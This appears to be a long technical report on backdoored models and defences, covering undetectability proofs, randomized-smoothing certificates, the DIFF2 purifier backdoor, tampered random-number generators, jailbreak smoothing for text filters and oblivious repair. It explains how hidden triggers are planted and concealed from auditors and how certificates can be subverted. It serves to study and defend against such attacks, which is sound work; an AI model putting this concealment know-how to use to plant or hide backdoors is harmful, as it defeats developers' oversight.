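| Images | Classifier | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
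| SVHN | Small convolutional network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, which is consistent with guessing. Flagging ten backdoored and ten clean models by coin toss would produce an average gap of about 0.18 between the shares flagged in each group.

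Checking accuracy is a much simpler test, and it does better on some of these models. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the clean comparison models averaged 86.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the backdoored ones averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both groups are roughly normally distributed, flagging every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and hardly any clean ones, an advantage of over 0.9. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the limit of very wide layers, but it shows that the guarantee did not hold for this network. The developer would need to know what accuracy to expect from honest training, which is often public for standard designs. The vision transformer is a more serious case because the backdoor lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.2 points.

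The proof also depends on an unusual definition of a clean model. Honest weights have a known distribution for random Fourier features but not for a trained network, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with the original plus the noise $\eta$. They argue that the noisy version is clean because it behaves like the original, and that any sound detector must therefore accept it. In their tests, the noisy and original models agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of images, depending on the dataset and network, and their accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points.

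This argument is reasonable for someone who must never accuse an innocent supplier. But a developer choosing a component can reject a model because its weights contain unexplained noise, even if the noise alone is harmless. The proof shows only that an examiner who finds noise can't efficiently tell whether it hides a backdoor, so detecting the noise may still be possible.

### Deep networks with a frozen random layer

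Bogdanov and colleagues published a statistical result in July 2026 that applies to deep networks meeting three conditions. The first layer must be a matrix $A$ of Gaussian random numbers that turns $n$ input values into a smaller number $m$ of values and stays fixed during training. The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink the differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

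The supplier picks a secret pattern $z$, with an entry of $+1$ or $-1$ for every input value. They then draw each row of $A$ from the usual Gaussian distribution, but only from among the rows whose product with $z$ is nearly zero. As a result,

$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

and the network gives almost the same output for $x+z$ as for $x$. Any random matrix of this shape has some patterns with a similar effect, but finding one from the matrix alone would mean solving a hard lattice problem.

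The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. This bound holds however much computing power the examiner has. The power of the backdoor grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$. Stronger compression in the first layer therefore makes the backdoor both harder to detect and more powerful.

Bogdanov and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, for their demonstration. Their first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers, which gives $\sqrt{256/784} \approx 0.57$. At that size the theorem guarantees very little concealment, and they leave an exact estimate of the distance to future work. They also describe a simple test based on the sum of the squared weights in the first layer. With 256 by 784 weights, an honest layer has an expected sum of 200,704 with a standard deviation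 of about 634, and the backdoor lowers the expected sum by up to 256. An examiner using only this sum would guess correctly about 58% of the time.

The backdoor was far stronger than the theorem requires. In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the secret pattern produced outputs hundreds of millions of times smaller than those from the best patterns that three search algorithms found. But Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors this strong are no longer statistically undetectable. They consider it plausible that no efficient test could find them, but have not proved it.

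This trigger makes two inputs that may look quite different produce almost the same answer, whereas a usual trigger makes two similar inputs produce different answers. It could defeat a system that compares images by their features, for example by making a visibly altered picture match the original. But the second input must be the first plus the secret pattern (or a multiple of it), so the attacker can't make a forbidden picture match a harmless picture of their choice.

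Ordinary classifiers don't meet the proof's conditions, which rule out compression after the first layer. A classifier with ten labels has to compress its features into ten scores at the end. The Fashion-MNIST network therefore produced a list of features instead of a label, and a separate classifier used them to reach about 89% accuracy.

### What an audit of the data and code would miss

An auditor could miss a trigger even if the supplier disclosed everything that suppliers usually withhold. In Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, the training data and the rules for updating the weights are the same as in honest training. Only the random numbers in the first layer come from a different source, so an auditor could read every line of the training code and every image without finding anything wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues' construction with random Fourier features has the same property,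 and revealing the random numbers afterwards doesn't help the auditor, because they look random.

A cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed program on the agreed data would fail for the same reason. The proof would treat the random numbers as an input, and the supplier would have chosen them. Goldwasser and colleagues mention three remedies: the client can supply the random numbers, the supplier can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly so that only one server needs to be honest.

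Checking a frozen layer could take little computation. Programs usually produce random numbers from a short starting value called a seed. If the client chose the seed before training, an auditor could regenerate the first layer with the same software and compare it with the delivered one, without repeating the training. This doesn't work for a network whose training changes every layer, because the file no longer contains the layers' initial weights. It also doesn't work for an existing model whose developer chose the seed or didn't record it.

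None of these constructions shows that a supplier could plant an undetectable backdoor in a denoiser by choosing the random numbers used in diffusion training. The proofs need random weights that stay unchanged in the finished model, whereas ordinary training adjusts them. Goldwasser and colleagues name a backdoor that survives this adjustment as a goal for further research.

### Do the proofs cover purifiers and guard models?

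No white-box proof covers an ordinary diffusion denoiser or a practical language model. Choudhary and colleagues' method needs final layers that assign a label, but a denoiser outputs an estimate of the noise. Bogdanov and colleagues' method needs a frozen random first layer and no later compression, but image denoisers commonly train all their layers and compress the image before enlarging it again. Kalavasis and colleagues' result would apply only to an obfuscated language model.

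A developer who can only send queries is in a worse position. The signature construction works on any classifier, including a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe". The attacker would need room in the message for a signature, which could look like a random string or a long web address. The supplier of an online guard model wouldn't have to build the signature check into the network, because ordinary software on the server could do it. The theorem is about changing labels, but the same kind of software could run alongside a purifier and return a harmful image whenever a signature was valid.

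The lack of a proof that backdoors are undetectable is not evidence that a model is safe. No theorem shows that DIFF2 is undetectable, but the entropy test that Li and colleagues proposed still had trouble with DIFF2's untargeted version. The theorems matter mainly because they limit what a developer can claim. The claim that examining the weights would reveal any backdoor is false for some networks and unproven for the rest.

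### When a defender can win

Other theorists have looked for conditions under which defence is possible. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) changes the rules of the game between attacker and defender in two ways. The attacker must make the backdoor work for a trigger that a referee picks at random, and the defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input, rather than judge the model in advance.

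If the model belongs to a class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples, the defender can win this game efficiently. The defender labels fresh ordinary inputs with the suspect model and trains a new model on them. Those inputs almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the new model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. If the two models then disagree on an incoming input, that input may contain the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues use a similar idea for language models, with a retrained reference model. Christiano and colleagues also showed that efficient defence is possible for some classes that can't be learned efficiently. But if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for the class of all programs of moderate size.

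Large neural networks fall somewhere between these cases, and nobody has proved where. A developer also can't count on the trigger being random. In DIFF2, the attacker designed the pattern to fool classifiers, so a purifier retrained on clean images would remove it, but a new classifier trained on the old one's answers might also be fooled.

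## Which guarantees hold however the model was trained?

For some networks, no examination can rule out a hidden trigger. But a developer can sometimes prove that no trigger below a certain size can change the model's answer. This proof requires no information about how the model was trained. The main method is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the majority answer.

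### Voting over noisy copies

The standard form of the method comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let $f$ be any classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise $\delta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\delta) = c]$$

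Suppose $f$ gives the top label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

This distance is the certified radius. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. By convention, colour values run from 0 to 1.

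The formula works because changing an image shifts its whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and most noisy copies of one image could equally have come from the other. The votes therefore can't differ much. In the worst case, a change of length $d$ leaves the original label with a share of

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

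With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the label keeps at least 91% of the votes after a change of length 0.5 and at least 63% after a change of length 1. The guaranteed share falls to 50% at length 1.16, so the certificate does not cover larger changes.

This argument requires only that $f$ apply the same rule to every copy and receive nothing except the noisy image. So $f$ could be a network with a backdoor, even one that no efficient examiner can detect.

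### Adding a downloaded denoiser

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which makes $p_A$ low and the radius small or zero. Early versions of randomized smoothing therefore needed classifiers trained on noise. With one of these, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, meaning that 49% of test images had the right label and a certified radius of at least that size. Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier instead:

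$$f(x+\delta) = f_{\text{clf}}(\mathrm{denoise}(x+\delta))$$

Denoised smoothing reached 33% certified accuracy when its inventors trained their own denoisers. Carlini and colleagues used OpenAI's public diffusion model unchanged and reached 71.1%, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result by any method. Their certified accuracy fell to 54.3% at radius 1, 29.5% at radius 2 and 13.1% at radius 3.

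A diffusion model expects a particular amount of noise at each timestep, so the developer has to pick the timestep at which

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

Colour values in these models run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so noise of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1 on the model's scale. The matching timestep has $\alpha_t = 0.5$. Carlini and colleagues then remove all the noise in a single step. This is faster than running the full sampling loop, and their classifiers were also more accurate on the resulting images. They suggest the full loop loses information about the photograph because each step adds fresh noise.

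The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier as one function, so it doesn't depend on where the denoiser came from. A backdoored or badly trained denoiser can lower $p_A$ and shrink the radius, but it can't make a correctly calculated certificate false. The developer calculates the radius with the installed denoiser, so the result already reflects any harm the denoiser does to the votes on that image.

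The 71.1% figure dates from 2022 and is probably no longer the record. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a significant improvement from adapting the classifier to the slightly unnatural images that a denoiser produces. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested variants on ImageNet that denoise in several steps, and found that voting over five denoised versions instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on ordinary images. These papers change the models and the sampling, but the certificate still provides the same kind of guarantee as in 2019.

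### A radius from actual votes

A developer can't observe $p_A$, so they have to estimate it. They usually classify a small number of noisy copies to find the leading label, then a much larger number of fresh copies to calculate a lower bound on $p_A$. Setting the runner-up's $p_B$ to its worst case, 1 minus that bound, simplifies the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, with the bound used for $p_A$. If the bound is not above one half, the classifier abstains.

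With noise of 0.5 and a true $p_A$ of 0.99, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16$. The radius that can be certified from a finite sample of votes is slightly smaller. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$, which limits the certified radius as follows.

| Votes for the top label | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 of 10,000 | 0.9865 | 1.11 |
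| 10,000 of 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 10 million of 10 million | 0.99999931 | 2.41 |

Using a thousand times as many copies raises the largest possible radius only from 1.60 to 2.41. Adding more noise would raise it faster, but would also make the photographs harder to recognise.

Each certificate takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on a data-centre graphics processor, so the 100,000 copies they used for each certificate took about two minutes. For ImageNet they report 1.5 seconds per image, so 10,000 copies would take more than four hours. A developer could certify a sample of test images and use fewer votes in the product, but those certificates would cover only the test images, not the photographs that users upload.

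A certificate also has a small chance of stating too large a radius, up to about 1 in 1,000 at 99.9% confidence.

In use, the developer normally receives the photograph after any attacker has changed it. The certificate still helps. If the received photograph has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker's change was smaller than 0.5, the original lies within that radius and would have received the same label. The developer can't tell from the certificate whether the change was that small.

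### What DIFF2 does to certified accuracy

Li and colleagues also tested their DIFF2 backdoor in denoised smoothing. They used 500 test images from each dataset, noise of 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies per image.

| Dataset and radius | Clean denoiser, ordinary images | Clean denoiser, triggered images | Backdoored denoiser, ordinary images | Backdoored denoiser, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
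| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 61.4% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 48.3% | 46.7% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 28.8% | 27.4% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 1.0 | 17.3% | 16.6% | 15.4% | 4.7% |

The fall from 59.8% to 8.7% is consistent with the proof. For 59.8% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the certificate guarantees that no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the correct answer, even with the backdoored denoiser in place. This covers every trigger within that limit, including ones Li and colleagues never tried. The 8.7% comes from separate certificates, calculated around the triggered images.

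A triggered image doesn't count towards certified accuracy if its label is wrong, if the classifier abstains, or if the label is right but the radius is too small. Li and colleagues don't say how many images fail for each reason. A wrong label can have a valid certificate, because the proof covers only whether the label is stable, not whether it is correct. For example, if the classifier labels a triggered photograph of a cat as a truck with a certified radius of 0.8, every image within 0.8 of the triggered one is also labelled a truck. The original photograph may be further away than that and still be labelled a cat.

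Such an image would mislead a developer who treated a large radius as a sign that the label was right. Certified accuracy on ordinary test images would not reveal the backdoor either. The backdoor lowered it by only 1.6 percentage points at radius 0.5, and with 500 images per test, the standard error of the difference between two independent results near 60% is about 3 points.

### How large is the trigger?

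Whether a certificate covers the DIFF2 trigger depends on the trigger's length. By default, the attacker blends a pattern into the whole photograph at a weight of 0.05. If the pattern consists of zeros and ones and the photograph is a medium grey, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 0.025, which gives a length of

$$0.025 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.39$$

Real photographs would give somewhat different results. If the pattern stays within the normal range of colour values, no value can change by more than 0.05, so the length can't exceed 2.77.

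A typical trigger is therefore much longer than the radii of 0.5 and 1.0 in the table. The results support this, because if the trigger were shorter than 0.5, every ordinary image with a radius of at least 1.0 would still have a radius of at least 0.5 after the attacker added the trigger. Certified accuracy on triggered images at radius 0.5 would then have been at least about 44%, but it was 8.7%.

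For a trigger of length 1.39, the proof would guarantee a triggered image a radius of 0.5 only if the original image had a radius of at least 1.89. With noise of 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 1.60, so the proof did not cover the figure that fell to 8.7%.

A weaker guarantee does hold for the images with the clearest votes. If $p_A$ for the original photograph is above 0.997, the radius exceeds 1.39, and the smoothed classifier must give the triggered version the same label despite the backdoor. Li and colleagues report no results for radii above 1.0, so it isn't clear how many images would qualify.

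By the same arithmetic, the certified changes are small compared with others an attacker might make to a 32-by-32-pixel image.

| Change | Length |
|---|---|
| Every colour value by 2.3 of 255 levels | 0.5 |
| DIFF2 trigger at default strength, typical case | about 1.4 |
| Every colour value by 8 levels, the limit Li and colleagues set for ordinary attacks | 1.7 |
| A patch of 5 by 5 pixels, each value by half the range | 4.3 |
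| Every colour value by 24 levels, the limit for Choudhary and colleagues' trigger | 5.2 |

Even an ordinary attack at its full strength of 8 levels makes a change longer than any radius that 10,000 copies could certify at this noise level. A small patch also counts as a large change because it alters each of its pixels a lot. On larger images, a fixed radius allows an even smaller change per pixel. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet images have 150,528 colour values, and a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by about a third of one level. No such change can fool the classifier, but an attacker who can alter the whole file is free to make a larger one.

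Distance is also a poor measure of some kinds of harm. Slightly shifting or warping a detailed photograph can put it very far from the original by this measure, even though a person would hardly notice the change. If the attacker sends a different photograph, there is no original to measure from. The certificate also needs a label to vote on, so it doesn't cover a purifier whose cleaned image is shown directly to a person.

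### Oddities in the published figures

The certified-accuracy results for DIFF2 include an impossible increase. On triggered CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy rises from 8.7% at radius 0.5 to 17.4% at radius 1.0, and CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern. An image certified at radius 1.0 is also certified at radius 0.5, so at a single noise level certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. Li and colleagues printed the same numbers in the 2024 preprint and the final 2025 version.

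Li and colleagues suggest that larger disturbances break up the trigger. That could explain the increase if they used more noise for the larger radius, since the radius itself adds nothing to the image and can't disrupt a trigger. But they state a single noise level of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues chose the best of three noise levels for each radius, and perhaps Li and colleagues did something similar without saying so.

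The clean baseline is also surprising. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, Li and colleagues report 48.3%, whereas Carlini and colleagues reached 32.1%, or 35.5% after fine-tuning. At radius 0.5, Li and colleagues' result is the lower one, at 61.4% against 63.0%. A difference in scale might explain this. Carlini and colleagues halve their radii to convert them from the diffusion model's scale to the usual one. If Li and colleagues did not, their radii of 0.5 and 1.0 would correspond to 0.25 and 0.5, and their results would be lower than Carlini and colleagues' at both. On the model's scale, the typical trigger would be about 2.8 long, which is larger than any radius that can be certified with 10,000 copies.

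Both versions also give the significance level as 0.5. Taken literally, this means each certificate has only 50% confidence instead of the usual 99.9%. This may be a misprint, but it can't explain the drop from 59.8% to 8.7%, because with 9,900 of 10,000 votes the radius is 1.16 at 50% confidence and 1.11 at 99.9%.

Finally, 8.7% of 500 images is 43.5 images, so some of the results must be averages over several runs or come from a different number of images. These problems can't explain the backdoor's effect on triggered images, which is far too large, but the individual percentages are not reliable enough to use in a safety case.

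### Tampered noise

The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) examined what happens when an attacker controls the program that generates the random numbers. They altered the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, so that it changed a few of the bits that determine each noise value. They then certified 500 CIFAR-10 images, using noise of 0.25 and 10,000 copies of each image.

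The most effective version made every noise value positive, so the votes came only from noisy copies on one side of each image and missed those on the other. Among images that received the same label from the tampered and untampered procedures, the tampered radius was more than twice the untampered one in 18% of cases, between 1.5 and 2 times in another 10%, and smaller in 24%. Versions that altered fewer noise values had weaker effects.

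The largest overstatement was by a factor of 81. At this noise level, 10,000 copies can't certify a radius above 0.80, so the correct radius in that case must have been below 0.01. The certificate made an almost worthless guarantee look good. Smaller overstatements matter too. In tests on ImageNet by Cohen and colleagues, cited by Dahiya and colleagues, the chance of finding a change that altered the answer was 17% when the search extended to 1.5 times the certified radius, and 53% at twice the radius.

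Dahiya and colleagues report that the tests recommended by the US standards institute NIST for random-number generators missed the attack at their default settings. Those tests examine streams of bits for use in cryptography, so it makes more sense here to test the noise itself. If every value is positive, the average is about 0.8 standard deviations instead of 0, a difference that would be detectable from a few hundred values. Detecting subtler tampering would require more careful tests of the distribution's shape.

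This matters for a developer who downloads a model with the supplier's sampling code, because that code may generate the noise. The developer can avoid the problem by drawing the noise with a separately obtained library on a machine they control.

Dahiya and colleagues point out that an online service could use a diffusion model to remove the developer's noise and substitute its own. If it did this to every copy by the same fixed rule, the certificate would still hold, because the substitution would be part of the function $f$. But a service could also recognise that thousands of requests are noisy copies of one photograph, average them to recover it, and answer all of them consistently. The votes would then no longer be independent, and the radius would not be valid. A developer can rule this out by running the downloaded weights on their own machine and not letting the model keep any memory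 between copies.

### Certificates for text filters

Gaussian noise can't be applied directly to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that a language model works with a fixed vocabulary, and there is no meaningful way to add 0.3 to a word. A certificate for a text filter needs a different kind of randomness and a different measure of distance, such as the number of changed words.

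One possibility is to hide words at random. Suppose a filter judges many copies of a 100-word message, each showing only 10 randomly chosen words, and returns the majority verdict. If an attacker replaces three words, the share of copies in which none of the three is visible is

$$\frac{90 \times 89 \times 88}{100 \times 99 \times 98} \approx 0.73$$

Suppose a filter judges many copies of a message, each showing a random tenth of its words, and the majority verdict decides. If an attacker replaces three words, about 73% of the copies contain none of them and stay the same, so the attacker can influence at most about 27% of the votes. If the filter judges more than about 77% of the original message's copies unsafe, no replacement of three words can change the result. Like the image certificate, this guarantee holds for any filter, including one with a backdoor. But few filters could recognise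 a harmful request from a tenth of its words, and showing them more words weakens the guarantee.

If the attacker can only add text, the developer can use a method called erase-and-check. The developer runs the filter on the whole message and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the message if the filter flags any of them. Suppose the attacker can add up to 20 words at the end. The developer checks the 21 versions made by removing the last 0 to 20 words, and one of these is the original request without the trigger. If the filter blocks that request, the system blocks the longer message too, whatever the trigger does to the filter.

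The number of checks depends on where the attacker can put the trigger. If the trigger is one unbroken phrase of up to 20 words anywhere in a message of 120 words in total, the developer needs 2,211 checks. If it is up to three separate words scattered through a message of 103 words, the developer needs 182,208. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless messages. Errors on similar texts are usually related, so the true figure would probably be lower.

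SmoothLLM, the best-known smoothing method for language models, gives a weaker guarantee. Robey and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to protect chatbots against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and Robey describes it in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and combines the model's responses. It needs no retraining, but it reduces performance on ordinary prompts to some extent.

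SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this is rarely true in practice. In tests with two kinds of jailbreak, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed instead of dropping to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after $k$ changes. The value of $\varepsilon$ comes from experiments with known attacks.

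That makes the certificate more realistic, but it no longer holds for every attack. A majority vote over 11 copies is correct 98.8% of the time if the random changes disable a jailbreak in 80% of copies, but only 25% of the time if they disable it in 40%. A backdoor trigger could easily survive in most copies, because some of the backdoored models in Microsoft's scanner tests responded to just a fragment of the trigger, and an attacker can train a model to accept damaged versions. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure $\varepsilon$ for it.

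More recent work extends the theory but does not remove this difficulty for an unknown backdoor. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences for language models as a class, and adds a step that repairs the disrupted prompts so the model stays useful on ordinary requests. The guarantee in the title concerns jailbreaks, so a developer would have to check whether the conditions of the analysis also hold for a trigger that somebody trained into the filter.

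Guard models that read images can use Gaussian smoothing on the image. Shieldstral, for example, already answers yes or no, which gives the smoothing procedure a label to vote on. For models that answer in free text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a separate classifier, called an oracle, that sorts the answers into categories such as harmful and harmless. The proof then covers the model and the oracle together, so if the oracle mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, the certificate can guarantee that mistake as it would a correct verdict. The method covers changes to the image only, not a trigger in the accompanying text. Certification normally requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input, which is impractical for large models. The paper studies how much of the certified radius remains with fewer copies.

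## Can a trigger be made harmless without finding it?

Mitigation means changing a model, or how a system uses it, so that a backdoor does no harm whether or not anyone has found it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They prove that, for some simple kinds of model, a developer can remove even the undetectable backdoors that a 2022 paper first proved possible.

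### What counts as a secure repair

Many different models can have the same good average accuracy. An attacker picks one of them that fails where it suits the attacker, and a secure repair takes that choice away. The repair procedure receives the suspect model $f$ and, if it needs them, correctly labelled examples of the task, and produces a new model. The new model must be accurate, and it must also satisfy

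$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{G},\ \mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}) \le \mu(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the distribution of repaired models, and TV is the total variation distance. $\mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}$ is a distribution of clean models that depends on the task but not on $f$, such as the distribution of models the developer might get by training honestly. The bound $\mu(s)$ shrinks very quickly as the developer's repair effort $s$ increases. The repaired model therefore has practically the same distribution whether the supplier is honest or malicious.

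The definition requires $f$ to be accurate on average, which the developer can check with a random sample. It also requires the correct answers to follow a simple enough rule, which the developer usually has to assume. Finally, the repair must take far fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the developer could discard $f$ and train a replacement.

A global repair produces a new model, while a local repair returns only the answer the clean model would give to one input, so the developer has to run it again for every input. For numerical answers, Goldwasser and colleagues also use a weaker standard that only requires each repaired answer to be close to the clean one.

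### Asking about other inputs

The repairs rely on random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s. A function has this property if its value for any input can be calculated from its values for randomly chosen inputs.

For example, suppose the correct model multiplies a whole number from 0 to 100 by 7 and takes the remainder after division by 101. The supplier delivers a model $f$ that is right for every number except 20, where the correct answer is 39. To get the answer for 20, the developer picks a random number $u$ from 0 to 100 and calculates

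$$f(u) + f(20-u) \pmod{101}$$

If $u$ is 63, then $20-u$ is −43, which wraps around to 58. The model returns 37 for 63 and 2 for 58, and the sum is 39.

Each of the two numbers is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so the attacker can't predict which questions the model will receive. The calculation fails only if $u$ is 0 or 20, which happens about 2% of the time. If the developer repeats it with five random values of $u$ and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1 in 13,000.

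More generally, if $f$ is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, one such calculation fails with probability at most $2\epsilon$, wherever the attacker put the errors. Random testing can measure this average error rate, and self-reducibility turns it into a guarantee for every input.

Randomized smoothing also queries the model on other inputs, but they all lie near the original. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), an attacker can defeat it by planting the backdoor in the entire neighbourhood of one target. An attacker could defeat a secure repair only by making the model worse overall, which testing would reveal.

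### Where the proofs apply

Most real inputs don't wrap around. A colour value of −43 is impossible, so the developer can't query the model with it. For linear functions of ordinary numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a straight line through the input of interest, so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the permitted inputs. They then extend the line through the model's two outputs back to the original input, repeat this several times and take the median.

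Small errors grow in the process. If the two points $x$ and $x'$ lie at distances of 0.8 and 1 from the input, the estimate is

$$\frac{1 \cdot f(x) - 0.8 \cdot f(x')}{0.2}$$

An error of $e$ in each answer can become an error of $9e$ in the result. When the model takes more input values, the points tend to lie closer together relative to their distance from the input. The following table gives the main results for $n$ input values, omitting some constant factors.

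| Correct answers are close to | Type of repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Local | Errors grow by a factor of $20n$ |
| A linear function with harmless noise in the labels | Local | Errors grow by a factor of about $n^{0.9}$, and the repair needs labelled examples |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | Local | Errors grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$ |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | Global | The suspect model must already be very accurate |

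A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the factor in the first row would be 61,440. To get within 0.1 of the right answer, the developer would need a model accurate to about 0.0000016 on most images. For a polynomial of degree 2, the factor would be around 150 million.

The last row concerns Fourier-heavy functions. Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of simple patterns, each of which depends on whether the number of yeses in some group of inputs is odd or even. A function is Fourier-heavy if every pattern in the sum has a substantial weight. Short decision trees, which reach an answer by asking a few yes-or-no questions, are Fourier-heavy. The repair first queries $f$ to find out which patterns matter, then ignores $f$ and estimates their weights from labelled examples. The attacker can therefore affect only the list of patterns, and changing that list would make $f$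 too inaccurate to pass the initial check. The check is strict, since for a tree that asks three questions the theorem requires $f$ to be wrong on at most 0.04% of inputs.

All four results assume that every permitted input is equally likely. Photographs don't meet this assumption, since almost every possible grid of pixels looks like noise. There is also no known way to calculate the clean version of one photograph from the clean versions of random others, or the right verdict on one message from verdicts on random messages. The proofs therefore don't cover a purifier or a guard model.

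No general method for making triggers harmless without finding them can provide the missing assurance. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answers have no structure, querying $f$ is no more useful than collecting labelled examples, because the answers for some inputs reveal nothing about the rest. A repair would then need about as many resources as training from scratch. They call their evidence preliminary and ask whether broader classes of suitable functions occur in real data.

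The closest later work seems to be *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024, published at ICML 2026), which automates the search for self-reductions. Its method runs a program on random values, fits possible relations by regression and formally verifies the results. The paper doesn't address backdoors, and it's hard to see what a verifier could check for a function as loosely defined as "harmful content".

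### Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation

Practical repairs change the model without proving that any trigger has been made harmless. The simplest is fine-tuning on clean data. Pruning removes neurons that respond abnormally or that hardly respond to clean inputs. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers.

Recent evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. In 2026, Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning their backdoored image classifiers reduced attack success inconsistently across networks and datasets. They consider it unreliable as the only defence. In language models, the backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues survived three stages of clean training, whereas the language-switching trigger studied by Souly and colleagues slowly weakened.

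One reason for such results is that training changes only the weights that affect the model's answers on the training data. Consider a neuron with the output

$$\max(0,\ w \cdot x - b)$$

If $w \cdot x$ stays below $b$ for every clean image, the neuron outputs zero, and small changes to $w$ don't affect the model's errors on those images. Training to reduce those errors therefore leaves $w$ unchanged, even if a trigger would activate the neuron. Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at every step, but with a typical learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, 10,000 steps remove only about 1%. Most backdoors are probably less isolated from the rest of the model, which may be why fine-tuning sometimes works.

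Pruning would remove this neuron. It is less suitable when the same neurons handle both ordinary and triggered inputs, because removing them also damages normal performance. The DIFF2 backdoor in purifiers probably relies on such shared neurons, since the denoiser processes a triggered image in nearly the same way as any other.

A distilled model doesn't inherit any weights from the original. As in the defence by Christiano and colleagues, it also won't learn a trigger that never appears in the data used for imitation. But a trigger that occurs in ordinary text, such as the file path used by Hu and colleagues, could appear in that data and carry the backdoor over. Distilling a large diffusion model may also require much of the data and computing power that the developer hoped to save by downloading one.

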